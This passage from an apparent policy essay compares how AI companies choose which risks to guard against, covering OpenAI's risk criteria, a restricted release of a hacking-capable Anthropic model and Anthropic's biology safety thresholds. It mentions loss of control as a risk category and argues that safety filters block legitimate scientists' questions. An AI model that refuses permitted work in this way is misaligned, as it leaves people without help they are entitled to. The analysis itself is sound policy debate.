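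OpenAI's April 2025 framework has the most explicit rule for selecting risks. A risk has to be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" compared with 2021, and either instantaneous or irremediable. To count as plausible, it needs a causal path to the harm but not an estimate of its likelihood. Severe means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Using these criteria, OpenAI selected biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI that improves itself, and dropped persuasion, which an earlier version had included. Fraud that cost $100 billion over several years would probably not qualify because it would be neither instantaneous nor irremediable.

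The other companies select different risks. AI Frontiers points out that Anthropic's policy did not address manipulation or comprehensively manage cyber offence, while Meta's left out loss of control. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its list in September 2025. The lists would agree more closely if they came from a shared ranking of expected harm, since the companies sell similar models to similar customers.

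Murray and colleagues object that company frameworks set thresholds for capabilities, which are only a source of risk, and not for risk itself. In aviation, for example, the US regulator sets a risk threshold by requiring that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours. An AI company has no comparable record of attacks from which to estimate such a rate. It can test whether a model has reached a capability threshold, and that can still be a good trigger for action, but it can't use the threshold to decide whether an engineer's time is better spent preventing biological misuse or fraud.

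### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so they could use its hacking ability to secure their own software. Anthropic had test results for that ability but could not know how many attackers would use it, or how much damage they would do before defenders fixed the flaws. A limited release was reasonable even for someone who thought a wave of attacks unlikely, because Anthropic could widen access later but nobody could undo attacks that followed a general release.

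The Frontier Model Forum questioned whether the model was a jump at all, which also counts against the restriction. If the lead was small, the restriction deprived ordinary users and smaller companies of a useful defensive tool while adding little safety. Openly available models were four to eight months behind, so the restriction could only provide a short delay anyway.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, complains more broadly that companies decide for themselves which models are dangerous and how much protection is enough. It calls for government agencies to publish, within six months, a common hazard scale modelled on the categories for nuclear facilities and the safety levels for biological laboratories. Independent examiners would check the safeguards. A common scale would have made Anthropic's decision easier to judge and harder for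 a competitor to undercut. However, the scale would cover only weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, so it would do nothing for victims of common fraud.

The restriction on models of this class lasted about two months. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use with safeguards that pass some requests to a weaker model, as described in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. The restricted period had given defenders time and produced many reports of software flaws. But Anthropic could not learn from it how criminals would use the model, so the wider release had to depend mainly on the new safeguards.

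### Anthropic's biology thresholds

Anthropic's May 2025 decision on biology relied on even weaker evidence. Its policy required stricter protection, called AI Safety Level 3, for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 could do this but could not rule it out, so it applied the stricter level. In one of its trials, participants writing plans for acquiring a biological weapon scored an average of 63% with the model and 25% with only the internet.

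The rule puts the burden of proof on showing that a model is safe, which resembles minimax regret. Unnecessary safeguards cost Anthropic money and annoy some customers, while missing safeguards could contribute to an epidemic. Unlike pure minimax regret, the rule needs some evidence before it applies, since tests had cleared earlier models. It still includes no estimate of how many people would attempt an attack.

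Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, objected that Anthropic had weakened the standard about a week before applying it. The new version no longer required protection against theft of the model by employees who had access to systems that process its weights. The change may have been sensible, since such theft is very hard to prevent. But a standard that a company changes just before having to meet it provides much less assurance than a fixed one, and outsiders can't easily tell whether the company was correcting a mistake or making the standard easier to meet.

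Others can object that the precaution was unnecessary. The laboratory trial of mid-2025 models gives them some support, although it could not rule out that the models doubled novices' success. Filters also block legitimate questions from working scientists, and some of that work moves to more permissive models, as happened when the reseller diverted biology questions away from Claude. If a safeguard mostly moves requests elsewhere, it protects the company's record more than the public.

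Anthropic now has separate thresholds for help with known chemical and biological weapons and, at a higher level, help with novel ones. It treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the threshold for known weapons, and in November 2026 it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the one for novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with that judgement in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened. If he is right, a developer has to strengthen its safeguards before the tests are conclusive, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.
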